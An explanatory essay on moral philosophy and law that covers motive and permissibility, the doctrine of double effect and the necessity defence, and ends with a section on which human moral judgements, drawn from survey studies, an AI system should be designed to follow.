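Suppose two drivers each run a red light to get a bleeding passenger to hospital, one out of concern and the other for a promised reward. Philosophers such as Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argue that an act's permissibility usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on which of them moved the agent. The passengers need a doctor equally badly, and telling the greedy driver to wait at the light would only hurt the passenger. The greed is still a reason to think less of that driver, who might have refused to help someone unable to pay.

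On this view, people aren't necessarily mistaken when motive hardly affects their verdict in a severe case, such as that of the instructor on the hijacked plane. The larger effect of the husband's loyalty in the syphilis story is harder to defend, because it isn't obvious why past loyalty should make it more acceptable to lie to his wife about a possible infection.

Defenders of the *doctrine of double effect* think the agent's state of mind can affect whether an act is permissible. On their view, it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees as a side effect, but wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. Elizabeth Anscombe and John Finnis defended versions of this view, and Moore notes that Nagel came to explain some moral limits on harming people in a similar way. The doctrine concerns intended harm, so it isn't a reason to condemn the driver who only wants a reward. It might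 be a reason to condemn a driver who takes the passenger to hospital but runs the light hoping to hit a rival on the crossing.

Motives also seem to affect permissibility in some cases. An employer may be free to turn down a job applicant, but not because of the applicant's race. So the claim that motive matters only to character is more plausible for rescues than for acts in general.

Some philosophers also separate the act from the agent in the opposite direction, suggesting that torturing an innocent person to save a thousand others would be wrong but that the torturer would deserve praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives no useful guidance, since someone facing the choice would not know whether to avoid doing wrong or seek the praise. The greedy driver's case doesn't raise this problem, because getting the passenger to hospital is permissible whatever anyone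 thinks of the driver.

### Necessity and imminence

The legal *defence of necessity* allows some people to break a rule to prevent a greater harm. A comment on the Model Penal Code gives the example of a mountaineer roped to a companion who has fallen over a precipice. The mountaineer holds on as long as possible and then cuts the rope, which slightly hastens the companion's death but saves the mountaineer, who would otherwise have died too.

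Courts have not always accepted that saving more lives is enough to justify killing. In 1884, an English court refused the defence of necessity to two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy and eaten him to stay alive. In an American case from 1842, a crew threw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat. According to Moore, the court said that this would have been justified if the crew had chosen the victims by a fair procedure. A fair procedure would have saved the same number of lives, so the court was also considering how the crew treated the people who died.

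Many courts also require the threatened harm to be imminent. A distant harm may never happen, and people who have time can usually call the police or find another lawful solution. The requirement makes it harder for people to justify breaking any law they dislike by predicting that the law will eventually do harm.

Critics say that imminence is a poor test of whether someone needed to break the law. If a hiker bitten by a rabid dog broke into a closed clinic to get the vaccine, a court that applied the imminence requirement strictly could reject a necessity defence because the illness might be months away, even though the hiker needed treatment at once and had no alternative. The Model Penal Code avoids this problem by requiring that the agent believed the act was necessary to avoid a greater harm, without separately requiring that the harm was imminent. But it is usually easier for judges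 to tell how soon a harm would have happened than whether the agent had any other option.

If imminence matters in law only as evidence that the harm is likely and that there is no alternative, a short deadline has no moral weight of its own. A driver who knows that a passenger will die without treatment and that no ambulance can come has as good a reason to break a traffic rule with an hour left as with five minutes left.

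### Which human judgements a machine should follow

If people judge differently depending on the situation, a developer who wants an AI system to share human values has to decide which judgements it should follow. Chen and Xie distinguish what people expect of a person in a given situation from what they expect of a machine, and both from how they think a designer should program the machine. These standards can differ. In the mine train experiment, people were less willing to permit the sacrifice once they considered the robot's programming.

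People may still not give a single answer when asked about only one of these. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent *should* do it. A system that followed their judgements of permissibility would let four miners die, while one that followed their judgements of what the agent should do would kill one miner to save the four.

Chen and Xie also cite research by Kneer and Viehoff on scarce resources, in which people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. The language models that allocated a kidney at random chose differently from most people, but they may have been closer to what people want from a machine. But surveys can't show which standard is right. A model trained to match people's verdicts on single accidents could learn to blame an unlucky mother more than most people think she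 deserves when they see both cases.
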